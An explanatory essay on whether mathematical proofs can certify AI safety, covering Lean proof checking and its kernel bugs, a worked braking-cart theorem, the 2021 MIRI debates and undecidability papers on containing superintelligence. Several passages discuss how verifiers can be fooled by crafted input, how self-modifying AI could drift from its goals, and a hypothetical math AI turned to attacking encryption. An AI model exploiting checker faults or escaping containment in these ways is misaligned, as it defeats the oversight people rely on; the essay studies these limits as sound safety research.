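# Can a mathematical proof certify that an AI system will behave safely in the open world?

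## What a proof about a machine establishes

Formal verification is the practice of proving, usually with a computer checking each step, that a mathematical description of a system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to trains, aircraft, surgical robots and compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine code). Some researchers want to apply it to artificial intelligence by proving theorems that would imply an AI system behaves safely. Critics answer that no known theorem both applies to a machine in unmapped surroundings and guarantees a good outcome. Who is right depends on what such a theorem contains, which the example of a cart rolling towards a wall is enough to show.

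### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

An ordinary mathematical proof is an argument meant to convince other mathematicians, who sometimes miss mistakes. Harrison's *Formal Proof* defines a formal proof as one written in an artificial language that permits only a fixed set of steps, so that a purely mechanical procedure can check whether it is correct. Nesterov's *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) credits one version of the definition to the mathematician David Hilbert. In that version, a proof is a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements in the list, A and "A implies this one".

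A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs and usually helps write them. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to Lean FRO's *About* page. A proof in Lean that 3 is odd has to supply a whole number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. In an example from de Moura's slides, *Lean*, k = 1 passes and k = 2 fails, since 2·2 + 1 is 5. The kernel is the component that accepts or rejects the proof. De Moura writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a kernel should be a few thousand lines of code, small enough for people to audit completely. Users don't have to trust the person or program that proposed k, because a wrong k only leads to a rejected proof.

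So an untrustworthy machine can write a trustworthy proof. An MIT (2026) lecture describes the design as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search". The physicist Max Tegmark compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the needle is hard to find but easy to recognise. In *Provably Safe AI*, he estimates that a proof checker needs only 300 lines of Python. In the most extreme case so far, in November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that by the next day the Lean community had certified, without first having to understand the argument, that the code proves the hypothesis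 as stated in Lean's shared mathematical library.

The kernel is itself a program, though, and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted only because of a fault in the kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the bug report, by their own account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. OpenAI's internal models then found three more such faults, which were fixed in the September release (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). All three needed deliberately constructed input, but that is little reassurance if a capable AI is constructing it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with several independently written kernels.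 One of those kernels now has a consistency proof, which Claude wrote under heavy human supervision, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. A false theorem would have to exploit faults in all the kernels at once, or in the tooling around them. That could happen, but a much larger risk, which no kernel can reduce, is that the theorem is correct but is about something other than what we meant to prove.

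Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone meant to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with Lean code, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined that code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the same day, Buzzard put the number of results with Lean code at 290 and found that in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In a paper about Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the headline theorem in the Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, so a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would have credited the check to the wrong statement.

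### A theorem about a cart

With prime numbers, a careful expert can read the formal statement and see whether it matches the intended one. A statement about a machine is harder to vet, because it has to describe physical things. It contains a system S, for instance a controller. It contains an environment model M, the mathematical description of everything outside the system that the proof assumes. And it contains a specification φ (the Greek letter phi), which is the property to be proved, written in mathematics. The theorem then has this form:

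> S, run together with M, satisfies φ.

Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, prove a theorem of this kind about a car approaching a stop sign. KeYmaera is a proof tool for machines in which a digital controller governs continuous motion. The formula they prove is init → [(ctrl; plant)*] req. It means that if the car starts in a state that satisfies init, req holds in every state the car can reach, however many times the controller acts and the car then moves. The controller ctrl is S, the requirement req is φ, and the equations of motion in plant, along with the starting conditions, make up M.

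The proof is short enough to give in full if we replace the car with a cart and the stop sign with a wall. The cart is at position p, moving at speed v towards a wall at position W. Its brakes reduce its speed by b metres per second every second, so it takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b) metres. At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², it stops in 2 seconds and 10 metres. The specification is p ≤ W, which means the cart may come to rest against the wall but must never run into it.

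The quantity to watch is p + v²/(2b), the spot where the cart would come to rest if it braked from now on. While the cart brakes, this spot stays put, because the cart gains ground exactly as fast as its remaining stopping distance shrinks. Coasting or accelerating moves the spot forward. So the controller needs a single rule, which is to do something other than brake only if the spot will still be short of the wall, or at it, the next time the controller gets to act. If the controller acts at least every ε seconds and the cart can accelerate at A, the extra room this takes is, by the derivation of Quesel and colleagues,

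> (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

For a controller that acts ten times a second on a cart that accelerates at 2 m/s², the extra room needed at 10 m/s is 1.41 metres, so the cart may keep accelerating at that speed only if the wall is at least 11.41 metres away. Suppose the cart starts at any position and speed that satisfy p + v²/(2b) ≤ W. Every round of control preserves this inequality, so by induction it holds for ever. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, p never exceeds W, and the cart never hits the wall.

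### A wet floor

Someone spills water on the floor, and the brakes now slow the cart at only 2 m/s². From 10 m/s the cart needs 100/4 = 25 metres to stop. Its controller, designed for b = 5, starts braking 10 metres from the wall, and the cart hits it at about 7.7 m/s.

The theorem is still true, but it applies only to carts that lose 5 m/s every second under braking, which this cart does not do on the wet floor. The failure is in model adequacy, the claim that nothing happens in the real world that the environment model rules out. No proof assistant can establish that claim, because checking it requires measuring real floors.

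An engineer can of course prove something more forgiving. Quesel and colleagues do this for road conditions by adding a disturbance factor d, so that the brakes deliver at least the fraction d of their nominal force, and the stopping distance in the controller's rule becomes v²/(2bd). With b = 5 and d = 0.4 that is 25 metres, and one theorem now covers the dry floor and the wet one. The price is a more timid cart, which at 10 m/s has to start braking 25 metres from the wall even when the floor is dry. And the assumption hasn't gone away. It used to be "braking is 5 m/s²" and it is now "braking is at least 2 m/s²", which is a much better bet, until somebody spills oil. (The cart could also measure its own braking as it drives, so that a failed assumption shows up before the wall does.)

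A worse modeling error than leaving out a puddle is to assume the property the proof is meant to establish. In a cautionary example, Quesel and colleagues model a cruise control that should never exceed a target speed, and write the equations of motion so that time can pass only while the speed is at or below the target. The proof succeeds even for a controller that only accelerates, because the model makes speeding impossible. The same mistake for the cart would be to write equations in which p cannot exceed W. The proof assistant would then correctly accept a safety proof for any controller, including one with no brakes.

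### Some cases of reality, all cases of a model

Testing fails in a different way, by leaving cases unchecked. A thousand test runs of the cart cover a thousand combinations of speed and distance, while the proof covers all of them. The gap is larger for software. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes an experiment in which Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for every file under 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) at every compression level. No test suite could cover more than a tiny fraction of those files. But the cart's test runs happen on an actual floor, so a tester who has never thought about friction may discover the wet-floor crash on the first rainy day, which another year of checking the proof would not reveal.

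Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in their work on automated driving, list simulation and testing among the methods that cannot be exhaustive. Simulation arguably shares the weaknesses of both testing and proof, since it tries only some cases and tries them on a model. Still, using one method can reveal mistakes in another. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car driven by a neural network on a highway avoids collisions on trips of any length. In doing so, they found mismatches between the written specification of the driving task and the simulator meant to implement it.

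The gap between model and reality matters more in some environments than in others. In chess it hardly exists, because the rules determine every possible position and legal move. A complete environment model fits in a rule book, and a proof that White can force mate in three covers every reply Black could make. The model is adequate by agreement, since a move outside the rules isn't chess. An open environment is one whose possible behaviour nobody has fully described in advance, and it includes other people and machines. The cart's warehouse is open in this sense. A second cart may come round the corner, or somebody may move the shelving so that the "wall" is three metres closer than it was yesterday.

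People are harder to account for than physical hazards like puddles, because some people look for whatever the model left out. Cryptography has the longest record of this. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break a certain encryption scheme only by factoring a very large number, which as far as anyone knew was infeasible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, recounts what came next in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting messages of the attacker's choosing. Later attackers broke other systems by measuring the electricity a computer used while it ran the cipher. Rabin's theorem remained true, because it had never covered attackers who could do such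 things.

### A blocked fire exit

Suppose now that the floor is dry, the brakes perform exactly as the model assumes, and nobody interferes. The cart brakes in time and stops half a metre from the wall, but it is blocking the fire exit. If a fire starts, the cart could trap people inside, even though it stopped short of the wall as proved.

Here the theorem is true, the model is adequate, and p ≤ W holds in the actual building, but the outcome is still bad. The failure is in specification adequacy, the claim that the outcome is acceptable whenever the specification holds in reality. "Never hits the wall" was a loose stand-in for what the owners wanted, since a cart with its motor disconnected would also satisfy it. They can add a clause about fire exits and, after the next incident, another about wheelchair ramps. MIRI concludes more generally that nobody can be completely certain a formal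 safety specification captures everything people care about, so "provably safe" never means a 100% guarantee. It also considers proofs well worth having because they complement testing and give engineers more confidence than they could otherwise get.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove this difficulty and may make it matter more. In the workflow that Tegmark proposes, a human writes the specification and an AI produces both the program and the proof that the program meets it, so the specification is the only part not backed by a machine check. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means, since a specification for a voting system or an AI safety monitor "encodes values, not just logic". Publishing the specification at least lets people see what they disagree about.

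A safety certificate, then, would be a proof together with good grounds for believing both model adequacy and specification adequacy, but strengthening the specification makes model adequacy harder to establish. A proof that p ≤ W needs a model of only the cart, the wall and the brakes, all of which an engineer can measure quickly. A proof that the cart never traps anyone in a burning building also needs a model of doors, fires and what frightened people do. As the specification moves from "doesn't hit the wall" towards "does no harm", M has to include more of the open environment, and somebody has to describe it correctly before the proof can begin.

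## The argument that no known theorem would do

A blunt argument that nobody can write such a description comes from a series of online conversations that MIRI hosted in late 2021. The main participants were MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares, and three researchers from outside MIRI: Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) lists all five as answering readers' questions when the series ended.

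In an early discussion, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for using proofs to keep AI safe. He said that formal logic can already describe everything relevant, from the laws of physics to computer hardware. Proofs take little computation to check, and an early AI prover had found proofs for 56% of the theorems in Metamath, a formal library of mathematics. He expected much better provers soon. So he proposed building computers that run an AI program only after verifying a proof that it stays within safe limits.

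Yudkowsky replied by asking what the theorem would be. His example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games and whose knowledge consists of enormous lists of numbers. Engineers can prove bounds on the rounding errors in MuZero's arithmetic, but people's fear is that such a system might be trying to harm someone. Yudkowsky saw no way to get from a theorem about the numbers to a conclusion about the system's intentions.

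Omohundro answered with the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. Its builders would model the robot's position, the property boundary, the computer and the program, and then prove that the robot never crosses the boundary. This is a good theorem of the same kind as the one about the cart, and it has the same weakness, since a robot that stays on the premises can still do harm there, such as by leaving the gas on. Omohundro didn't claim otherwise. He preferred not to rely on writing human values into mathematics yet, and wanted to start with very conservative limits and relax them as confidence grew.

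On 5 September, Ngo asked whether an AI trained only to prove theorems might be both superhuman and safe. Yudkowsky was more receptive than his reply to Omohundro would suggest. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, an essay that collects his remarks, quotes him imagining aliens who promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. He said humanity would then have a plausible way to survive, by building a narrow theorem prover and setting it to work. If anyone could name a theorem whose proof would save the world, he said, "I would pivot there!", but he didn't believe that anyone could.

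### Two strawberries and a useless theorem

Training an AI to pursue a goal may produce a system that pursues something else, much as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. A reader of the conversations proposed a theorem to rule this out: there is a method of choosing actions that never, while running, creates other goal-seeking processes that defeat the original goal. A suitable proof would also provide the method. The reader asked whether the trouble was that nobody could state the theorem properly, that it wouldn't help, or that searching for a proof was itself dangerous.

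Yudkowsky answered that the difficulty is mostly in stating the theorem. He asked how one would state that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate, inventing whatever technology that takes, without destroying the world. He said that anyone who could state this would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with at least human ability across most intellectual tasks). Bensinger (2022), in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, explains that Yudkowsky means the strawberry task literally, as a measure of how capable an AI would have to be to change the world's course. The 250% figure is obviously rhetorical. His point is that "two strawberries on a plate" is the easy half of the specification, and that the other half requires a mathematical definition of the world and of what counts as destroying it.

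The reader reasonably replied that a weaker theorem might guarantee the strawberries without guaranteeing the world's safety. Even that would be progress, because nobody knew how to build a machine that reliably pursues any chosen goal at all.

Soares gave the more careful answer, which starts by writing the proposal down. Let w be a description of the world that assigns an outcome w(a) to every available action a, and let U(o) measure how good an outcome o is. The reader wants a machine f that takes in w and returns an action. Suppose we ask for a proof that f, given a correct description, always returns the best action. Such an f exists, and mathematicians call it argmax:

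> f(w) = the action a for which U(w(a)) is greatest.

If the list of actions is finite, the proof is one line long, because f picks the best action by definition. The theorem holds for every description of every world, and it is no use to anybody. (One could ask for something harder, such as a method that reaches a decent level of utility on a limited budget of computation. Soares expected that to be very difficult to prove, and the result would still begin with "given a correct description".)

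Suppose the owners of the cart on the wet floor want it to reach the wall as soon as possible without hitting it, but w describes a dry floor. Argmax then brakes at the last moment that would work on a dry floor. As proved, this is the best action under w, but the cart crashes because the floor is wet.

An enormous part of the work, Soares argued, therefore lies in producing w and U, and he counted four difficulties:

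- Nobody yet knows the exact laws of our universe.
- A usable description has to be much coarser than those laws anyway, since no machine can plan a delivery by tracking quantum fields.
- Even with a good coarse description, working out what follows from an action is hard.
- Somebody then has to evaluate how good the resulting outcome is.

The first three concern the environment model and what one can calculate from it, while the last is the problem of specification adequacy. He thinks that people who had dealt with all four would have solved alignment and much of the problem of building a capable AI. They could then describe how to build a safe system directly, and would not need to ask another machine to prove a theorem.

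Soares limited his claim to known theorems because it rested partly on a search that had so far found nothing. He said he was not ruling out a mathematical statement whose proof would save us. Some simple mathematical question might be central to some decisive action, but he had never heard anyone propose one, and nobody seemed close.

### The premises

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

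1. An AI system capable enough to need a safety certificate will affect an open environment.
2. A theorem about the system has the form "S, run together with M, satisfies φ", where M is the environment model and φ the specification.
3. If M allows the environment to do anything at all, φ cannot be an outcome that the environment is able to spoil.
4. If M restricts the environment enough to make a good outcome provable, somebody has to show that reality respects M and that φ really is good. That is most of the work of making the system safe, and nobody has done it for an open environment.

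It follows that no known theorem passes both tests, being provable of a system in an unknown environment and implying a good outcome.

Premise 2 only restates what a theorem about a machine contains. None of the premises relies on undecidability, the fact that no program can answer every question about the behaviour of other programs.

Omohundro would resist premise 1. His list of useful jobs for AI includes compiling programs and designing proteins, and he saw no reason why either should require unsafe behaviour. For compilers this seems right. Protein design is a harder case. An AI protein designer can run on a sealed computer and provably do nothing except print DNA sequences, but once somebody makes the protein, the AI's output affects the open environment. Yudkowsky complained that people cannot judge what a DNA sequence will do by inspecting it. So a job is safely narrow only if people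 also use the result narrowly. Yudkowsky also held that any AI whose outputs people can fully vet is too weak to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. One can reject this claim about strategy and still want the protein designer certified.

### Why "every environment" asks too much

Premise 3 is a piece of logic, and the proof is short. Write E for the set of environments the theorem has to cover. A policy π is a rule that fixes what the system does after each possible history of observations. Write G(π, e) for the statement that policy π, running in environment e, brings about the good outcome. The theorem we would like is

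> for every e in E, G(π, e).

Suppose some environment e* spoils the outcome whatever the system does, so that G(π, e*) is false for every policy π. If E contains e*, the theorem is false no matter how π is designed.

Such spoilers are easy to find. For "two strawberries end up on the plate", e* could be a world in which an earthquake flattens the laboratory one second after the machine starts. For "nobody in the building dies", e* could be a world in which somebody there is about to have a fatal heart attack. If the environment "may be anything", it may be one of these worlds.

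An outcome can also be impossible to guarantee even when every environment is survivable. For example, a machine might have to open one of two identical doors, one of which has a bomb behind it. Wherever the bomb is, the policy of opening the other door succeeds. But every deterministic policy opens a particular door, so it fails in one of the two arrangements. A machine that tosses a coin still fails half the time. No policy π satisfies "for every e in E, G(π, e)" if each policy fails in some environment, even if that environment differs from policy to policy.

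A proof that the outcome is good with probability 99% still needs an environment model. In the earthquake world, the probability of a good outcome is zero, so getting 99% overall requires someone to state how likely earthquakes are, and a list of environments with their probabilities is itself an environment model.

One option is to keep every environment in E and prove a property that no environment can violate, because it concerns only the system's own outputs. For example, "Whatever it observes, this program never issues a command to open the valve" can be true in a world with earthquakes, provided the hardware executes the program faithfully, which some attacks on computer memory prevent. The difficulty is in getting from a guarantee about outputs to one about outcomes. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* shows how wide that gap can be, though that isn't quite its aim. It proposes a machine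 that produces only machine-readable proofs, which seems about as harmless as an output restriction can make a system, and asks how people could use it to prevent dangerous AI research. The plan is to make a great deal of money with the machine and fund a private intelligence agency. The essay suggests that the agency's most obvious use for the machine is to attack the world's most widely used encryption.

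A theorem can also cover every environment if it compares the system's performance with a benchmark that suffers from the same misfortunes. Suppose a program predicts rain by averaging ten forecasters, giving more weight to those who have done well so far. Its error each day is the gap between its predicted chance of rain and what happened, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for none. A standard theorem about learning guarantees that, with suitably chosen weights, its average error over T days exceeds that of the best of N forecasters by at most

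> √(ln N / 2T).

For ten forecasters and 1,000 days, that is about 0.034. The theorem assumes nothing about the weather. It doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because if all ten forecasters are hopeless, the program may be too. A fair benchmark is harder to define for a machine that acts, because its actions, unlike weather forecasts, can change what happens to it next.

The remaining option is to shrink E. The cart theorem does this by assuming brakes of a certain strength, which makes it possible to prove that the cart won't hit the wall. Of the three kinds of theorem, only this kind can show that an outcome in the world will be good, and it does so under stated assumptions.

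Most proofs about real software concern its outputs. Many proofs about learning agents use a benchmark, and proofs about neural networks that steer aircraft assume a model of the aircraft. A single project can combine these approaches, for instance by proving that a program's commands stay within limits and then assuming a model of the machine that receives the commands. The combined result depends on that assumption as much as the cart theorem depends on its assumption about the brakes.

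### How broad an assumption can be

The argument now depends on premise 4, and so mostly on what a theorem would have to assume. Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of learning agents, thinks critics have the wrong assumptions in mind. She was replying to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee with a background in software testing, who had offered a $1,000 prize for a modest proof about an image classifier and doubted that such proofs would ever scale. Kosoy answered that a theorem about AI can rest on a few broad features of reality instead of a catalogue of everything in the world: that influences act locally, that events at very different scales are largely independent, that there are limits to how much anything can compute, and that people are approximately rational agents in some suitable sense.

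In an older debate, Kosoy argued that a broad theorem can cover dangers nobody foresaw. Her opponent pointed out that bridges have collapsed through resonance, which happens when repeated pushes match the rhythm of a bridge's own swaying. He suggested that engineers who had never thought of resonance would either have proved nothing or proved safety from unrealistic assumptions. Kosoy replied that resonance already appears in the simplest mathematical model of anything that swings. More importantly, she said, if the engineers had proved the bridge stable under all forces up to a certain size and within a certain range of frequencies, the proof would have covered resonance even if nobody involved understood it, provided that the real forces stayed within those bounds.

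This is a good answer, and it corrects a careless version of premise 4 in which the modeller has to foresee every failure. A bound on forces covers wind, marching soldiers and things nobody has thought of. But engineers can measure the forces on a bridge and add a margin. There is no agreed unit for measuring whether "people are approximately rational", and a system that talks to millions of people will meet many who violate any particular version of that assumption. Kosoy treated the theorem as one part of a longer process, which runs from theory to models informed by experiment, then to engineering that tracks where model and reality differ, and finally to many kinds of testing, including formal verification. In that process a theorem mainly guides the design. Hatfield-Dodds reached a similar position, calling the ability to state theorems about AGI necessary for success but nowhere near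 sufficient.

The forum author Cinera gave a broader defence of theorems in 2022. Testing covers an AI system as it is now, in the situations the testers tried. Cinera wanted guarantees that would still hold when the system grows more capable, when it meets unfamiliar situations and when something is actively searching for its weak points. The theorems would have the form "X implies that this system is safe", and would be useful whenever people are more confident of X than they were of the system's safety. One commenter gave the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The commenter would have been comfortable switching on an AI that is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, without waiting for a proof of it.

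If X implies safety, the probability of safety is at least the probability of X. For a safety certificate, X is the claim that the environment model and the specification are both adequate. If the chance that the model is inadequate is 2% and the chance that the specification is inadequate is 3%, the chance of safety is at least 95%, however complicated the system and however long the proof. That is a lot to get from a theorem, but somebody has to justify the 2% and the 3%, and in the strawberry example nobody can write down the model or the specification those numbers would refer to.

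Another commenter warned Cinera that assumptions can fail where nobody thinks to look. A proof that a certain training process yields a safe AI might treat training as a smooth motion, like a ball rolling downhill, but real training moves in small jumps. At some delicate point, a jump could land on the wrong side of a ridge, and training would produce a different AI from the one in the proof. Cinera replied that this was doing theorems badly, and that one should begin with minimal assumptions that clearly describe our universe, check each result by experiment and only then build on it. Computer science works this way, since its abstract models of computation fit real computers very well.

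Computers do behave like their abstract models, but they're a favourable example. Engineers manufacture them to match the models and throw away the chips that don't, whereas nobody made cities or people to match a model.

### From "might work" to not asking

MIRI was once the organisation most people associated with provably safe AI, but its staff always denied wanting certainty. In a 2005 mailing-list passage that MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted proof for its reliability over long chains of reasoning. If the logical system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He had in mind an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own program. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 99.99% chance of preserving the AI's goals. After 10,000 rewrites, the chance that the goals have survived is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37%. Proving each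 rewrite correct would prevent this decline, but a mistaken assumption at the start would also persist through all 10,000 rewrites.

By October 2013 MIRI's message about advanced AI was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and that an unproved design definitely wouldn't. Even then MIRI didn't expect to verify a whole AGI, and suggested that perhaps only the top layer of control would be simple enough for proof. It also thought a friendly AI would be much harder to specify than a secure computer, because the specification requires philosophy, "and humans are notoriously bad at philosophy".

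Nine years later, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky no longer asked for proof. He wrote that he no longer cared what method people used, as long as it gave justifiable cause to believe that a sufficiently useful AGI would not kill literally everyone. He considered even that too difficult for the field as it stood. But he thought the problem was not impossible in principle, and that people could probably solve it if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work.

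In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. In its online supplement, under the title *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they answer no. They write that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, since we might be wrong about how the real world works, and they quote Einstein's remark that the laws of mathematics are not certain as far as they refer to reality. Even if such a proof were possible, they doubt it would be worthwhile, and they approve of society taking justified risks. But they think the risk from AI is far too large for a debate about proof to matter, and they compare having one to discussing the seatbelts in a car that is heading for a cliff.

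MIRI no longer claims that proof is indispensable, but its position has otherwise changed less than the slogans suggest. In 2013 it already held that no proof gives a 100% guarantee, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares use the same point to explain why they don't ask for one. The Einstein argument rules out only certainty about an AI, which may be less than they would like. The same argument applies to every bridge, since a calculation about steel is never certain to hold for real steel, yet engineers still sign off bridges. The argument doesn't settle whether people could assemble a proof together with good grounds for its assumptions, which is the question premise 4 raises. The evidence so far is that nobody has managed it.

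### Cheap proofs and the missing statement

When Yudkowsky imagined the aliens in 2021, he picked a theorem "only mildly far out of human reach" and was unsure whether a narrow prover could prove it. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Omohundro's forecast that machines would soon prove what a human mathematician can prove in a day now looks too cautious. Proof used to be the hard part of any plan to certify an AI system, but for many problems it is now easy.

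Claude, the machine that did it, also differs from the one in the story. Yudkowsky had hoped for a shallow mind that knew a vast number of mathematical patterns and little else, but Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and converses about anything. This difference hardly matters for a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though it would matter more if the model were also choosing which theorem to prove.

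Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so the provers of 2026 had a precise target, and mathematicians could confirm that the Lean version matched it. A Lean version can fail to match even a published statement, as Buzzard found in the Lean code that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers. The strawberry theorem has no published statement, so whoever wrote a safety specification could compare it only with their own idea of what they meant.

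Fast provers could still help people write specifications. Kosoy had suggested that once people can at least state the theorem they want, they might get the AI to prove it. The same AI can also check a draft specification for flaws. If the draft says "the cart never hits the wall", researchers can ask whether a useless controller also satisfies it, and the prover should soon find one that never starts the motor. Soares did this by hand in his argmax example, and automating it would let researchers discard bad specifications in minutes. But a prover searches only the model that people give it, so it would never find the blocked fire exit until somebody had put a fire exit into the model.

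## What undecidability results do and do not show

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program, however fast, can answer every question about what other programs will do. This implies that no single procedure can correctly judge every AI system. Several recent papers go further and conclude from this and related theorems that nobody can ever verify a powerful AI. But Turing's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, as in the earlier example of the cart that provably stops short of the wall.

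### Why no checker can judge every program

It can be hard to tell whether a program will halt, that is, eventually finish. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture halts only if the conjecture is false, so determining whether it halts would settle the conjecture.

The halting problem is to write a program H that correctly determines, for any program P and any input x, whether P halts on x. If H existed, we could write a program D that takes a program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own code. D then loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When we run D on its own code, it does the opposite of what H returns, so H is wrong about D. Therefore, no such H can exist.

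A perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist either. Suppose a checker takes any control program for the cart and always answers correctly whether the cart will ever hit the wall. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, write this controller:

> Keep the cart parked and run T on I. If T finishes, drive into the wall.

The cart hits the wall if and only if T halts, so a checker that determines whether the controller is safe also determines whether T halts. The argument requires only that running T neither causes harm nor prevents the harm that follows.

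Henry Gordon Rice generalised the undecidability of the halting problem in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, such as never outputting the letter X, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

These theorems rule out a checker that takes any program as input, always reaches a verdict and is never wrong, but they allow one that may answer "don't know". Proof assistants work in roughly this way. They accept a program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety, so they reject some safe programs, which is a better mistake for a safety certificate than accepting an unsafe one.

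A single system cannot be undecidable by itself, because undecidability arises only when one procedure has to work for infinitely many programs. If the only question is whether one particular program halts, either the procedure "print yes" or "print no" answers it correctly, and the difficulty is finding out which.

### A superintelligence that can run anything

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021) apply Turing's result to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They generously assume that people can already state precisely what counts as harm. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Permanently sealing the machine in a box doesn't count, because that also blocks harmless actions. They then prove, with the same argument as in the parked cart example,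 that no procedure can decide for every program and every input whether running the program harms humans.

The undecidability result in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" is a theorem about all programs, and applying it to one machine requires a further assumption. The paper claims that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, so judging it would mean judging every program. The paper dismisses formal verification as limited to restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input.

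*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published in February 2021 by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. The argument against containment also assumes that the AI might run any program, but engineers could design one that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people don't pick programs at random.

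CSER is right about the logic, but an AI that never runs arbitrary code would be unlike today's AI agents, which write and run new programs all the time. A better reply is that a proof can cover a machine that runs arbitrary code, as long as the proof concerns what the code can affect rather than what it computes. Suppose the cart's route planner can run any program, but its commands reach the motor only through the braking rule. The cart will still stop before the wall, however unpredictable the planner is.

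CSER doesn't claim that AI systems will be easy to predict. Complex programs can have unintended consequences, and CSER considers this a great potential source of risk. But this difficulty is practical and doesn't result from Turing's theorem.

### Building from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems, so they propose building only systems of a restricted kind. They assume that people have written a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns True or False. Engineers would start from a few components that provably satisfy the judge and combine them only by operations that provably preserve that property. This method allows infinitely many systems, all of which would satisfy the judge.

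Melo and colleagues also require the AI to always halt. An ordinary neural network does, because each output takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ of them and check every output with the judge. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ runs. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a default it approves.

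This assumes that for every input there is some output the judge approves, which isn't always true for a machine that moves. If the cart is moving at 10 m/s five metres from the wall, no command will prevent the crash. The judge has to intervene earlier, as the braking rule does, and calculating how early requires knowing the strength of the brakes, which means having an environment model. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Their method avoids undecidability but does not solve the problems of model adequacy and specification adequacy.

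In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that halting doesn't help enough, because although one can in principle check a fixed finite machine, no procedure can check a safety property across all possible finite machines. That is true, but Melo and colleagues proposed constructing safe machines, which doesn't require a procedure for judging all the others.

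Gumbau Mezquita's larger claim is that verifiably safe AGI is impossible, where an AGI is a system that can run any program and rewrite itself without limit. The theorems rule out an algorithm that quickly certifies every safe system and never certifies an unsafe one. The most interesting theorem concerns self-modification. Given a procedure that turns each version of a system into the next, no algorithm can decide, for every version, whether the update will leave its safety unchanged. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, applied to the property "keeps its safety status through the update" instead of "is safe". Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

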